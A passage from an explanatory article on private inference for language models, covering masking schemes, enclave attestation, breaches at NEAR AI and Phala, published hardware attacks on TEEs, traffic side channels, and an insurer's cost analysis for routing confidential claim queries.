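The protected machine subtracts MW and gets EW, the result it needed. Suppose the private number is 5, the mask is 7 and the weight is 3. The GPUs receive 12 and return 36. The protected machine subtracts 21, which is 7 × 3, and gets 15, which is 5 × 3.

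To subtract MW, the protected machine has to know it without knowing the weights. During setup, it therefore sends the cloud a public table of numbers, P, and the cloud returns P multiplied by W. For each new token, the protected machine multiplies P by fresh secret numbers, S, to make the mask:

M = SP, so MW = S × (PW)

The table P has fewer rows than W, so many different sets of weights would give the same PW, and the customer cannot work out the real ones. However, masks made from a smaller table do not cover every possible direction in the data, so some information about the text could in principle leak. A larger table would hide the text better but reveal more about the weights.

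The researchers trained an attacking program on text similar to the prompts and had it try to reconstruct them from the numbers the GPUs received. It recovered 97.6% of the tokens on average without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. The rate for answers fell from 97.5% to 1.25%. Talaria's output was identical to the original model's in every test.

In tests with up to 32 customers at once, Talaria responded faster than the other designs that used protected machines. Unlike an unprotected server, none of those designs can process several customers' prompts together, so some delay is unavoidable. Talaria is also designed for a cloud company that follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can, so it has no defence against one that deliberately returns wrong results.

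### Services on sale

Phala's *Private Inference* page lists seven services whose attestations customers can check with one program: Phala, Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, 0G, Fortanix and Chutes. Most of the models on the page are open-weight, such as GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Other companies build on these services. For example, the Brave browser's assistant, Leo, runs on NEAR AI.

The market for private inference is still small. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that three providers, including Phala, that OpenRouter is thought to have removed in November together handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens. He reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on it. For now, a customer who wants attestation may have to give up the strongest proprietary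 models.

### The NEAR AI incident

In November 2026 an intruder got inside one of NEAR AI's protected servers. The hardware worked as intended, but the software inside the enclave had a flaw.

NEAR AI used SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says a flaw let an intruder run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed the requests that server was processing, including those in confidential mode. The company did not say that anyone had copied them.

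The intruder then moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, along with data from 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to SGLang's developers.

According to Miller, SGLang has administrative functions that are meant to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. It relied on its own proxy, the program that passes on customers' requests, to block outsiders from those functions, but a bug in the proxy let a request through.

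Attestation could not have prevented this, because a measurement identifies a program but cannot show whether it has flaws. The customer's check would have correctly confirmed that the server had started with exactly the published software. That software contained the flaw, and the intruder used it after startup.

Software that runs models is large and changes often, so it is likely to contain more flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure of security flaws, has published details of six in SGLang, at least two of which could let an attacker run code. A provider can reduce the risk by putting less software inside the enclave, as AEGIS does, and by blocking the protected machine from making connections it doesn't need.

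### The Phala incidents

Phala's breach that autumn had a different cause. Miller writes that the server was running in a "developer bypass mode" and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, a software developer, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

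The affected requests reached Phala through OpenRouter. A customer who sends ordinary requests to a marketplace doesn't perform the attestation check, and so has to take the claim "runs in a TEE" on trust. Miller says OpenRouter was sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and that this traffic stopped after 11 November.

The system that starts and configures a protected machine can be as important to security as the enclave. In June 2026, an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud management system to change customers' protected machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that the attacker added a script that may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and told affected customers to replace their secrets.

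### Who reads the published code

Publishing the code helps only if people examine it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's services, which the company zkSecurity carried out in 2025. He found no private-inference provider with a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software.

Volunteers review much of the software instead. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's releases since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. It missed the two things the intruder needed, which were the bug in the proxy and the function that could run code.

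Venice, a service that resells private inference, had a flaw that four volunteer reviews missed, including one by Miller. The key for encrypting answers passed through Venice's servers outside the protected part of the request, so an insider or intruder there could have substituted another key and read the answers.

A professional audit before launch can catch such problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of Meta's system for summarising encrypted messages. The auditors found several flaws that would have broken the system's privacy guarantee, and Meta fixed them all. Some risks came from inputs that affected the program but were not included in its measurement. If a settings file outside the measurement can turn on logging, the operator can start logging prompts without changing the attestation.

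### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have also broken the hardware protections, mostly in laboratories and with the kind of control that a cloud company has over its own servers. This is a serious limitation because the cloud company is one of the parties a TEE is meant to keep out.

| Finding | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Extract keys from older Intel servers and forge attestations | Physical access | Phala stopped using the affected technology |
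| TEE.fail (2025) | Obtain keys from newer servers | Physical access | Control over where the server is and who can touch it |
| DDRop (2026) | Make Intel and AMD enclaves accept old encrypted data | Control of the server and physical access | Control over who can touch the server |
| Mior (2026) | Read and change an AMD enclave's memory and fake its attestation | Control of the server's low-level software | AMD firmware update |
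| Skyfall (2026) | Read secrets from an AMD enclave | Control of the host software | AMD processor update |

After WireTap, Phala (2025) moved from Intel's older SGX technology to Intel's newer TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode. Four weeks later, researchers published TEE.fail, which affects TDX. In its response, Phala (2025) pointed out that attestation alone does not prove where a machine is. A genuine chip in a stranger's garage can produce the same report as one in a guarded data centre. The insurer therefore needs a contract that specifies the data centre and who can enter it.

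The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) shows that new attacks have continued to appear. Mior and Skyfall, two attacks that followed in November, don't require anyone to open the server. In tests on one AMD processor, Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers think two older generations of AMD chips may also be vulnerable, but they did not test them.

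According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD's fixes for the chips are dated 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server makers then have to release their own updates and cloud companies have to install them, so some machines may stay vulnerable for months. The Stanford prototype and Talaria's tests used the AMD technology that Mior and Skyfall attack. A customer should ask which updates a provider has installed and set its checking program to reject older firmware.

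### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the words of a query but not its length or timing. Xie and colleagues report that the host of their sealed router can still observe the length of the request and answer, when each part arrives, which provider and account handled them, and how many tokens they used. Talaria also reveals the length of the prompt and the answer.

If an adjuster always attaches a 12-page medical report to an injury claim and a one-page invoice to a repair claim, an observer can tell the two apart by the size of the encrypted request. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that an observer could often identify the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model from the size and timing of its data packets, a problem they called Whisper Leak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text to the answers they stream, which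 disguises the length of each piece.

A customer can reduce the leak by padding every payload to one of a few fixed sizes and receiving each answer all at once instead of word by word. Padding uses more bandwidth, and waiting for the full answer means staff start reading later. TrustedARI also pads each part of a request to an agreed length to reduce the leak.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. It would remove the need for an enclave, because the provider would never decrypt the query. For example, the provider could add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and get an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. Only the customer has the key to read the result.

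Multi-party computation can also run a whole model. Several servers each hold fragments of the query that look meaningless on their own, and they process these fragments together. This protects the text as long as the servers' operators don't pool their fragments, so the operators should be independent companies.

Both methods are far too slow for the insurer's assistant. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, and each one takes much longer when the numbers are encrypted or split. Some steps inside a model are also hard to express using the operations these methods allow. PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours, and a system a hundred times faster would still need 15 minutes.

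Researchers have made encrypted inference faster since then, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that it still took too much computation to be practical for large cloud models. It works better for small, specialised tasks, such as scoring a loan application from twenty numbers with a simple model.

### When the insurer should pay for protection

Attested inference is most useful when the customer is mainly worried about the provider. If the attested code stores nothing, the provider has no old prompts for staff to read or for a court to demand. A court could order the provider to change the code, but that would change the measurement. The insurer's software would then stop sending queries unless it accepted new versions automatically. The insurer would still need a data-processing agreement.

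The protection is weaker against intruders who exploit flaws in the software, and the insurer can make a rough estimate of that risk. Two of the seven services on Phala's list reported in November that an intruder could have read requests. The exposure lasted one day at NEAR AI and about 19 days at Phala, an average of 10. Suppose that two breaches among seven services are typical of a year, and that an intruder can see a tenth of a service's traffic. The chance that any one query is exposed is then:

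(2 ÷ 7) × (10 ÷ 365) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.00078, or about 1 in 1,280

Two incidents are very little evidence, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate is still more realistic than assuming that the enclave never fails. If the service's larger open-weight model also saves 2 euros a query, the insurer gains by using it only when exposure would cost less than about 2,550 euros.

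The claims director sorts the 300 confidential queries by how much harm a leak would do:

| Queries per day | What they contain | Loss if one is exposed | Expected loss per query | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Repair claims with a name, address and number plate | 1,000 euros | 0.78 euros | Attested service |
| 220 | Injury claims with health details | 5,000 euros | 3.91 euros | Local model |
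| 20 | Fraud notes and lawyers' letters | 500,000 euros | 391 euros | Local model |

The 60 repair claims would bring a net gain of about 73 euros a day, minus any surcharge for the attested service. Rewriting the claims first would further reduce the loss from a leak.

For the other 240 queries, a better local machine may be the best purchase. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the canary study, reports that the cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for running models in-house costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams only the most sensitive work justifies this. The insurer's injury and fraud files qualify. The load is also light, since 240 queries in an eight-hour day is one every two minutes. Keeping these queries in-house forgoes 480 euros a day. If a better machine recovered a tenth of that, it would pay for itself in about five months, treating a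 dollar as a euro and leaving out electricity and maintenance.

The director buys the machine and approves a three-month trial of an attested service for the 60 repair claims. The insurer signs a contract directly with the service and runs the checking program on its own servers. The program rejects any machine that is in debugging mode, has outdated firmware or reports a measurement that the insurer's auditor has not approved. When the program rejects a machine, the local model answers the query.
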